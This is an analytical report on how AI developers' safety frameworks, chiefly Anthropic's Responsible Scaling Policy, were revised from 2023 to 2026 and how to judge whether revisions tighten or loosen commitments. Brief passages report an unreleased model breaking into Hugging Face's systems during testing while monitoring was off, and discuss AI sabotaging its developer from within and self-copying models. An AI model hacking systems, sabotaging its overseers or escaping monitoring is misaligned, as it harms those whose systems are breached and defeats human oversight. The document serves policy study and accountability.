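# What the revision histories of AI safety frameworks reveal about regulatory learning

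## What are AI safety frameworks, and what would it mean to learn from revising them?

An AI safety framework is a published document in which a company that develops advanced AI sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Severe risks are those that could cause catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others followed, under names such as *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Safety Framework*. The four companies named here have all since rewritten theirs, and Anthropic was on its ninth version by July 2026.

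Each revision changes what a company has promised the public, and the company usually gives a reason, often that experience exposed a fault in the old text. But the company may also have found the old text inconvenient. Outsiders will have trouble telling which motive led to an edit, since both can apply at once.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a fairly simple one. If a model reaches the capability threshold called High for biology and chemistry, OpenAI will not deploy the model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model reaches that threshold when it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help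 toward making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

To keep this promise, OpenAI has to test the model in a way that brings out its full ability and compare the result with the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI has to build safeguards, such as filters against misuse and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). An internal committee then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. For a higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

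A later version can change any of these parts separately. For example, a company can weaken the commitment "we do not deploy models that reach High" without changing its wording, by rewriting the definition of High.

The frameworks also contain a good deal of procedure around their if-then core. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides their contents into risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, breaks twelve frameworks down more finely. It found that all twelve had safeguards for deployment, nine had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting deployment. All twelve also had a clause about their own revision, but only eight had conditions for halting development.

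### How a framework differs from a law, a standard and a code

A safety framework differs from a law, a technical standard or a code of practice mainly in who writes the text and who can change it. The company writes its own framework, can revise it, and is its main enforcer. A legislature writes a law, and the state can punish anyone who breaks it. Expert committees at a standards body write a technical standard, such as ISO 27001 on information security, which is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. A code of practice falls between a law and a standard. Companies can sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but they cannot edit the code itself.

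The distinction between company policy and regulation is becoming less clear. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, though each company still decides most of what goes into it.

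Some developers have responded by splitting the document in two. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU code, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. Similarly, Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains voluntary, and the company addresses legal requirements elsewhere where they exceed or differ from the policy. Anyone who follows revisions therefore has to check which document contains a given promise, because a company could remove it from one and keep it in another.

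### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's first version took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into levels of danger, required safeguards for each level, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI (2023) issued a framework marked "Beta" on December 18 of that year and called it a "living document". Google DeepMind published its first version on May 17, 2024.

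Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and describe what the company would do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

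The Seoul text also covers revision. The companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", and when they do, the companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". A company can therefore weaken its framework and still honor the clause, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason, even a poor one. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks little beyond embarrassment. Still, outsiders can use the clause as a minimum test of any revision by a signatory.

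When METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) in August 2024, only three companies had detailed frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's latest available count, from December 2025, is twelve, with the addition of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, for a total of twenty. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So about ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty had not produced a framework that METR counted.

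### Versions, changelogs and redlines

A version is a dated text that replaces the one before it. A document's version history is the full series of versions, together with any record of the differences between them. Such records include changelogs, in which the author summarizes what changed, and redlines, which are copies of the new text with every deletion and insertion marked.

A redline shows every edit, while a changelog describes only those its author decides are worth mentioning. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic logged two edits to its policy as clarifications that did not significantly change the substance. Readers can use the redline to check that judgment line by line. Without it, they have to trust the changelog or compare two long documents by hand.

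Anthropic keeps one of the fuller public records of revisions, and METR's *Published company policies*, a separate index, lists the same versions in the same months. Of the eight revisions Anthropic lists, five come with a redline showing what changed. The three without one include version 2.0 and version 3.0, which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite. A redline of a complete rewrite is mostly a block of deleted text followed by a block of new text, which may explain the omissions. Still, redlines are missing for the versions that changed the most.

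### What it would mean to learn

Regulatory learning means changing rules because experience or evidence has shown how they could serve their purpose better. Its opposite here is drift, which is change made for convenience or under pressure, without new evidence about risk. The idea of learning through rules is much older than AI, and three bodies of work help define it precisely.

*Organizational Learning* (1978), by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, gives the best-known account of how organizations learn. When a thermostat turns on the heat in a cold room, it corrects an error without anyone asking whether the setting was right. Argyris and Schön called this single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, people respond to an error by questioning the norms and objectives that defined it as an error. They also distinguished an organization's espoused theory, the account it gives of its own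 conduct, from its theory-in-use, the rules an observer would infer from that conduct. A safety framework is espoused theory. Its text can change while practice stays the same, and practice can change before the text does. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI imposed new monitoring on its most capable training runs while the 2025 text of its framework remained unchanged.

The political scientist Peter Hall sorted policy changes by depth in "Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State" (1993), a study of British economic policy in the 1970s and 1980s. A first-order change adjusts the setting of an existing instrument, such as an interest rate. A second-order change introduces a different instrument for the same goal. A third-order change alters the goals themselves, as when Britain abandoned Keynesian demand management for monetarism. Hall's first two orders roughly correspond to single-loop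 learning, and the third to double-loop learning.

Anthropic's policy supplies an example of each.

- *Adjusting a number.* In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between its tests of a model's dangerous capabilities from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and it said that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.
- *Replacing an instrument.* In February 2026 it introduced Risk Reports, recurring public assessments of the risks of its models, and moved from fixed levels of safeguards toward written arguments that a model is safe enough.
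- *Changing the goal.* The same revision dropped the aim of holding the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The stated concern became the total risk from all developers together.

Hall's orders measure only the depth of a change, which does little to show whether the change reflects learning or is suspect. Anthropic's move to a six-month interval is an example. Anthropic had some evidence for it, because the extra days had produced better tests, but the new interval also made the rule easier to keep. Whether testing improved over the following year would help show if the revision reflected learning.

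If learning means serving a purpose better, it is harder to identify when a revision replaces the purpose, because the document no longer contains a fixed standard. The natural outside standard is the reason anyone wanted frameworks in the first place, which was to keep severe harm from AI unlikely. By that standard, Anthropic's new goal could be an improvement, because the world may end up less safe if a careful developer pauses and careless ones do not. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the product of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, but conceded on this particular point that the situation it had in mind "has not yet arisen". The argument for the new goal therefore rests on a forecast about competitors, which may be correct, and not on experience.

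The third body of work concerns rules designed to be revised. In "Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation" (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American programs that both revise their rules when new knowledge appears and work to produce that knowledge. They found only a handful. The standard example is air quality regulation under the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national limits every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. In "Adaptive Regulation" (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguished rules that adjust automatically when an indicator changes from rules that an official reopens at discretion.

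Safety frameworks combine automatic and discretionary adaptation. An if-then commitment adapts automatically because it requires stronger safeguards as a model's capabilities increase, without any change to the text. The clause that lets the company rewrite the text allows discretionary adaptation. When a developer rewrites a threshold that its models are about to cross, it uses that discretion to override the automatic adaptation, and this kind of revision most needs an explanation.

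The EU's AI Act uses "regulatory learning" in a narrower sense, tied to regulatory sandboxes. These are controlled settings where a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time under a public authority's supervision. One purpose of a sandbox is to contribute to "evidence-based regulatory learning". In a sandbox, mainly the authority learns, and its evidence comes from supervised trials. In the wider sense, legislatures, standards bodies and developers that revise their own frameworks can also learn.

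### The puzzle

A safety framework has to change if it is to reflect what its developer learns. The first frameworks covered models that did not yet exist, so some of their content was bound to be wrong. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that monitoring was not running on the model because, by the chief scientist's account, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then concluded, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. Keeping the old text for the sake of consistency would have been hard to defend.

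Yet a framework that a company can change at will may not bind the company at all. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to amend the promise. Rivals, governments and the public can rely on the promise only as far as they expect it to still be in force then.

Planned adaptation suggests a partial solution, which is to settle in advance when a revision may happen, on what evidence, and who must agree. The revision clauses that METR collected do some of this, to varying degrees. Google DeepMind promised a review at least once a year and named the evidence it would use, including its record of adherence and its test results. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised an annual external review. Anthropic required board approval and publication before a change takes effect. Microsoft promised a discussion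 every six months and said that scientific advances might remove existing requirements as well as add new ones. Magic, a small developer of coding models, reserved the right to raise its threshold, with its board's approval and outside advice, if public evidence showed that more capable models were safe. None of these five companies gave an outsider the power to refuse a change. Apart from the law, the check on them is that other people can compare the old and new versions and object.

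The table lists the versions available for such a comparison as of December 2026, covering the Seoul commitments and four leading developers. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is the source for that company's dates. The date of Meta's second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is less certain, but it was probably published by April 8, 2026, when Fortune (2026) mentioned an updated Meta framework.

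| Document | Versions and dates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 1.0: Sep 19, 2023<br>2.0: Oct 15, 2024<br>2.1: Mar 31, 2025<br>2.2: May 14, 2025<br>3.0: Feb 24, 2026<br>3.1: Apr 2, 2026<br>3.2: Apr 29, 2026<br>3.3: May 26, 2026<br>3.4: Jul 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Beta: Dec 18, 2023<br>2: Apr 15, 2025<br>Further revision announced Aug 18, 2026 |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | First version: May 28, 2026 |
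| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 1.0: May 17, 2024<br>2.0: Feb 4, 2025<br>3.0: Sep 22, 2025<br>3.1: Apr 17, 2026 |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | 1.0 and 1.1: 2025<br>2: probably by Apr 8, 2026 |
| UK government, Seoul commitments | First published: May 21, 2024<br>Signatories added: Feb 7, 2025 |

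## How can one tell whether a revision tightens or loosens a commitment?

A revision tightens a commitment if it rules out conduct that the old text allowed, and loosens it if it allows conduct that the old text ruled out. To tell which has happened, a reader has to work out what each version would have let the developer do, which a list of edits does not show. Anyone with both documents can do this, mostly by reading them slowly.

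### Comparing two versions

The reader first matches each provision in the old version to its counterpart in the new one. A redline does most of this matching. Without one, working from the old text to the new is safer, because a deleted promise does not appear in the new document. Company summaries can miss deletions. On its web page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 of its policy as adding a general commitment to reevaluate its capability thresholds. But the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also records that the company had dropped an older promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

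The next step is to separate the obligations, since one sentence can contain several. Anthropic's clause on policy changes contains four. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with an outside trust, the company publishes the new text before it takes effect, and the company records the differences in a changelog. A later version could drop any one of these and keep the other three.

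Predictions are easy to mistake for promises. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's stricter set of protections for models that might help an amateur build a weapon of mass destruction. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported a figure of 5.2% and described this as fulfilling a commitment. If Anthropic later deleted the 5–10% estimate, it could call the edit a correction to a forecast, but its own report would be evidence that it had treated the estimate as a commitment.

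The reader can then compare each obligation on seven points. For each point, the table shows a provision from version 2.2 and an invented edit that would loosen it.

| Point of comparison | Provision in version 2.2 | An edit that would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | ASL-3 security covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees | Removing a group |
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards apply once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of mass destruction | Counting only help that no other source could supply |
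| Required safeguard | Anthropic must be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights | "Reasonably protected" |
| Timing | Full testing follows six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold rise in training computation adjusted for better algorithms | Twelve months |
| Room for discretion | Executives may approve interim safeguards that give the same level of assurance | Dropping "the same level of assurance" |
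| Outside checking | A third party reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Review by Anthropic's own staff |
| Consequence | If interim safeguards fail, Anthropic withdraws the model or deletes its weights | A promise to reassess the risk |

Software can find the edits, but a reader still has to work out which specific acts the revision newly allows or forbids. If the reader cannot think of any, the developer has probably changed only the wording.

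### Changes that cannot be ranked

Let O be the set of actions that the old text permits, and N the set that the new text permits. If N lies wholly inside O, the revision tightens the commitment. If O lies wholly inside N, the revision loosens it, and if the sets are equal, only the wording has changed. Often, though, each set contains actions that the other lacks, and the revision is then neither tighter nor looser by this test, because set inclusion is only a partial order.

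It is usually unclear whether a large revision tightens or loosens a framework overall, because it changes many provisions at once. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which GovAI called the policy's most significant update yet, dropped a unilateral commitment to pause and added a duty to publish Risk Reports. A fair summary includes both changes. Anyone who also gives an overall verdict is weighing one risk against another and should state how much weight each received.

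A revision can also replace one kind of requirement with another. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced tests it had specified in advance with a duty to argue that a model is well short of the thresholds. A dangerous model could get through the old rule if the tests missed the danger, and through the new one if the people judging the argument wanted to be persuaded. Neither rule is stricter for every model, so the best a reader can do is imagine particular models and ask whether each version would have allowed their release.

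Counting words or edits is a poor way to tell whether a revision tightens a commitment, though it looks more objective. An edit count gives a moved comma the same weight as a deleted safeguard, and a word count scores a longer promise as stronger even when the added words are exceptions.

### Anthropic's version 2.2

Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, changed one footnote. Anthropic called it a "minor revision", but people disagreed sharply about it. The old and new footnotes are short enough to compare in full.

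The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to guard against theft by "internal employees" in both *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2. The two versions differ in a footnote to those words, so a reader who compared only the main text would miss the change. In the version 2.1 footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promises controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

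Anthropic changed the exclusion by removing "highly" and adding "or". An insider previously had to be both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state to fall outside the standard, but under the new wording it is enough to be either sophisticated or compromised by a state. The footnote also grew from 43 words to 94, so a reader judging by length would think Anthropic had promised more.

Most of the extra words are definitions, and they make the exclusion wider than it sounds. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access. Under a literal reading, an employee who has no access today but could request it fits both definitions.

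Of the seven points in the table, only scope changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could meet the standard without an effective defense against an engineer who has routine access and decides to sell the weights to a criminal gang. The old phrase "most insider risk" left some room for exceptions, but it did not exempt such engineers as a class. The other part of the change, the exclusion of state-compromised insiders, mattered less because the main text of both versions already excluded state programs that target the company through its insiders.

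On a strict reading, the revision also tightens the commitment slightly. The new promise drops the word "most", so Anthropic arguably owes fuller protection against staff who have no access, though those staff are the easiest to stop. Another edit does not appear in the changelog. Version 2.1 tied further improvements in insider protection to preparations for ASL-4, the next level up, while version 2.2 ties them to "higher security levels" in general. The new wording is vaguer, but it is hard to name any conduct that it newly allows.

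Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two dangers that trigger ASL-3 security. For weapons of mass destruction, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. For models that can automate the work of a junior AI researcher, it worried mainly that the AI itself might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

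Critics objected within days. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees the exclusion covered, and it could include much of the technical staff if ordinary research requires access to the relevant systems. They also doubted that the company could remain highly protected against organized crime, which the standard still covers, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. They noted that ASL-3 has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, by which point the weights could be much more valuable to a thief.

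The critics' most serious suspicion was that Anthropic's security might have met the new standard but not the old one. They inferred this from the timing, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, eight days after the revision took effect. They allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary protections that met the old standard but cost too much to maintain.

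Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the activation as a precaution, since the company had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3. But Anthropic also reported that it could not rule out the need, and under its policy, such a model counts as having crossed the threshold. The standard was therefore probably compulsory, so the company had a strong reason to want it to be achievable that month. Opus 4 was Anthropic's first model released under ASL-3, so the old footnote never governed a release.

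Anthropic did have defenses against insiders. It says any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. An engineer acting alone would face these controls whatever the footnote excludes. The company also promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. These measures may well exceed what the new text requires, but they don't establish whether Anthropic had met the old requirement.

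The definitions later caused a second dispute. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that model weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic was unlikely to withstand corporate spies at those companies. Much of the debate was about who counts as an insider. An Anthropic employee understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, including some at partner companies, but could not explain why the text referred to systems. A critic replied that readers had expected the term to cover 50 to 100 people, while the employee's reading seemed to cover 2,000 or 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had such access, and believed that Anthropic was meeting the standard. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of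 its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, so in cases like this the company itself decides what it has committed to.

### Telling learning from drift

Loosening a commitment can still be the right decision, because experience may show that a rule demanded too much. Four tests help separate learning from drift, although a determined company could fool any of them.

The easiest test is whether the company gave a reason for the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell adaptation from retreat. Version 2.2 passes this test. But a reason is easy to write, and a company can think of one after it has made the decision.

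It therefore helps to ask what else the stated reason for a revision would justify. If the danger from automated AI research does not depend on theft, it gives Anthropic little reason to guard the weights against anyone, yet version 2.2 still requires ASL-3 security for that danger. The reason supports a much larger change than the one Anthropic made. The argument about weapons fits the edit better, because it at least depends on how many people could steal the weights.

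Evidence that predates a revision is harder to invent. Anthropic had such evidence when it lengthened its testing interval in 2024. For version 2.2, it cited its threat models, but no incident, security exercise or count of employees. Some earlier evidence weighs against that revision. In October 2024, Anthropic published nonbinding plans for ASL-3 that included a structured program against insider threats and an end to persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, so it evidently thought then that insiders were worth defending against.

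A company can manipulate the result of this test by choosing which evidence to publish, since it holds most of it. An honest company can also fail the test, because it may have to warn about a new danger before there is any evidence of it.

A reader commenting on version 2.0, under the post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, raised a related objection. The reader asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility when, after a year, it presumably knew more about the risks. The objection is fair, but a company can also learn from experience that it knows less than it thought. Anthropic said it had dropped a fixed safety margin from its tests because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

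Another test is whether the change could plausibly have gone the other way. If a developer's revisions were equally likely to ease or increase the burden on it, five in a row that eased it would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the odds may not be even. A developer whose first draft was too cautious will mostly loosen it as it learns, and a developer that wants to look balanced can add a few stricter rules that place no burden on it. A stricter rule on insiders in version 2.2 might have delayed a model that was eight days from release, so it is hard to imagine that revision being a tightening.

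The most informative test is whether anyone later checked that the change worked, so it can't be applied right away. For rare events, the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of insider theft was 1% under the old rule, and the loosening might have raised it to 5%. A year without a theft would have a probability of 99% if the loosening did no harm and 95% if it did, so an uneventful year would barely help distinguish the two. A better check would be to have testers with an engineer's normal access try to take the weights.

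Companies can get around this test by setting an easy exercise or by replacing the rule before anyone has studied its effects. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy nine months after version 2.2. The argument that jailbreaks matter more than theft may be correct, but given the timing and how little evidence there was on insiders, version 2.2 looks more like drift than learning.

### What published ratings add

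Ratings apply the same criteria to every framework, which an outsider comparing two versions by hand may not do consistently. The SaferAI study scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two more reviewed the scores. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

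Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap is largest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best practices together would score 75%. Comparing companies can help test a company's argument that it loosened a promise because nobody could keep it, since a rival may already be making a similar one. The rival's promise is weaker evidence if the rival has never had to act on it.

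The study also compared successive versions from the two companies that revised their frameworks while it was under way. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises between February and August 2025, and lost points on outside verification and information sharing. Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils that oversee its framework, and lost points on its advisory and challenge functions. The comparison shows whether each score rose or fell, but not by how much.

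Small edits would barely change the totals. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a fall from 75% to 50% on one would lower a company's total by less than 0.4 percentage points. The study also credits the presence of a commitment, not its quality. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2. A rating of this kind could give extra credit to a more detailed footnote on insiders even though it protects against fewer of them. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

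The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, publishes a broader rating called the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in it, across six domains. The Index covers many safety practices beyond frameworks, so a company could improve its grade without editing its framework. The difference in coverage also affects the rankings. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Index rates Google DeepMind higher.

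Comparisons of ratings over time are misleading when the scoring method changes between editions. SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. The later study scored only the frameworks, partly because a paper may describe something the company did once and has not promised to repeat. A company with many publications and a thin framework could therefore score lower in the later study without having changed anything.

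The remedy is to score the old text again under the new method. The total change then splits into two parts:

- *The effect of the revision:* the new text's score minus the old text's score, both under the new method.
- *The effect of the method:* the old text's score under the new method minus its score under the old method.

Suppose a company's score falls from 40% to 30% after both its framework and the scoring method change. If the old framework scores 28% under the new method, the revision raised the score by 2 points and the change of method lowered it by 12. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores, so other researchers could apply the same criteria to older versions.

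## How did Anthropic's policy change between 2023 and 2026?

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, more often than any other leading developer has revised its framework. Most of the revisions were small, but two changed how the policy works. Anthropic dropped many of its specific rules in version 2.0, then in version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause that those rules were meant to support.

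Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy made many numerical commitments. Anthropic promised to test its models at least every three months, to spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's full ability, and to keep a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and dangerous ones. It specified the tests in advance and promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It also promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Someone with access to the company's records could have checked many of these promises by comparing dates or doing simple arithmetic.

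### The rules Anthropic relaxed in 2024

In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic published a list of four ways in which it had not followed the policy as written. Version 2.0, released at the same time, changed the relevant rule in each case.

| Shortfall under version 1.0 | Rule in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | The limit is six months |
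| It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required | The policy no longer specifies tests in advance |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts | Testers must match the effort of likely attackers, and the 1% figure is gone |
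| The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer | Testers give informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results |

The buffer guarded against a model becoming dangerous between two tests. Full testing was due after a fourfold rise in adjusted training computation or when the time limit was reached. Suppose the warning point was set at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below that point could grow fourfold before the next test and still reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level. Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict such margins.

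That admission is believable, and a promise is of little use if nobody can measure whether it is kept. But a developer unsure of its margin could test more often, whereas Anthropic lengthened the time limit in the same revision to avoid rushed tests. Each change is defensible alone, but both rules protected against the same danger, and the company relaxed them together without discussing how they interacted.

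In all four cases, it also became harder for an outsider to show that Anthropic had broken the rule. The company concluded from its review that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance. It deserves some credit for publishing the shortfalls, since few outsiders could have discovered them.

In the largest change, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. According to the changelog for all versions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Anthropic therefore ended board approval of the tests and added review of the conclusions instead. Staff would write up the evidence in new Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, and the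 company would seek internal criticism and the views of outside experts.

Some of the other loosenings are easy to overlook. The changelog lists two of them under headings that begin with "Clarified". In the first, Anthropic removed a commitment to protect models under its ASL-2 security standard against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on another model's outputs, because it reasoned that these models were not yet dangerous enough for it to matter. In the second, it stopped requiring intensive red-teaming (attacks by hired or in-house testers) for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, and asked for access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. It would instead respond with more testing and faster preparation.

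Anthropic also tightened the policy in version 2.0. It added a capability threshold for automated AI research, gave the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties, and promised to maintain a public page with overviews of past reports. These additions are mostly procedural, whereas the relaxed rules mostly govern how much testing or protection a model gets.

### A promise that disappeared between versions

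The promise to define the next level's tests in advance was useful because it required Anthropic to describe how it would recognize the next danger before it had a valuable model that might pose that danger. The company wrote in the March 2025 changelog for version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain" this promise.

That phrase does not specify the date. The promise probably lapsed in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, but the changelog entry for version 2.0 does not mention it. If it lapsed then, anyone relying on the changelog would have thought for more than five months that the promise was still in force. Anthropic eventually disclosed the change.

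Anthropic said that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so a rule about "the next level" added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This explains why the old wording no longer fitted, but not why the company couldn't have kept the old rule's purpose by promising to define tests for the next threshold on each list.

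In Version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, and it split its threshold for automated research into two. These changes clarified which abilities would call for protections beyond ASL-3, but not how the company would test for them. Less than two months later, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. Its original promise would have required tests for ASL-4 by then. That same month, Version 2.2 narrowed the insider threats that ASL-3 security has to cover.

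### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, the policy opened with a promise that stated no exceptions. In version 2.2, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and a table compares the two for each capability threshold. One threshold covers models that could help a well-supported team create a new biological weapon worse than any past pandemic. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably misuse or steal such a model. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level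 is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers about them. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The plans include a firm promise to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, whatever Anthropic's rivals do, for models that could help people with basic training build known types of weapons. Anthropic loosened its policy most for more dangerous models, which the old promise to pause was mainly meant to cover.

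Three competitor clauses fill some of the gap:

- *Anthropic in the lead.* If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Careful competitors.* If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
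- *A better safeguard elsewhere.* If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A model counts as highly capable only when it crosses the threshold for automated research, so neither of the clauses that require a delay applies to a model whose only extraordinary ability is designing biological weapons. The clauses also don't require Anthropic to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the situation the company had in mind when it rewrote the policy.

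Two new kinds of document accompany the clauses. Anthropic sets public goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them, though it says they are "not hard commitments". It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the threats from its models, gives an overall level of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve it. This makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse, because the decision no longer rests only with the two people most involved in running the policy.

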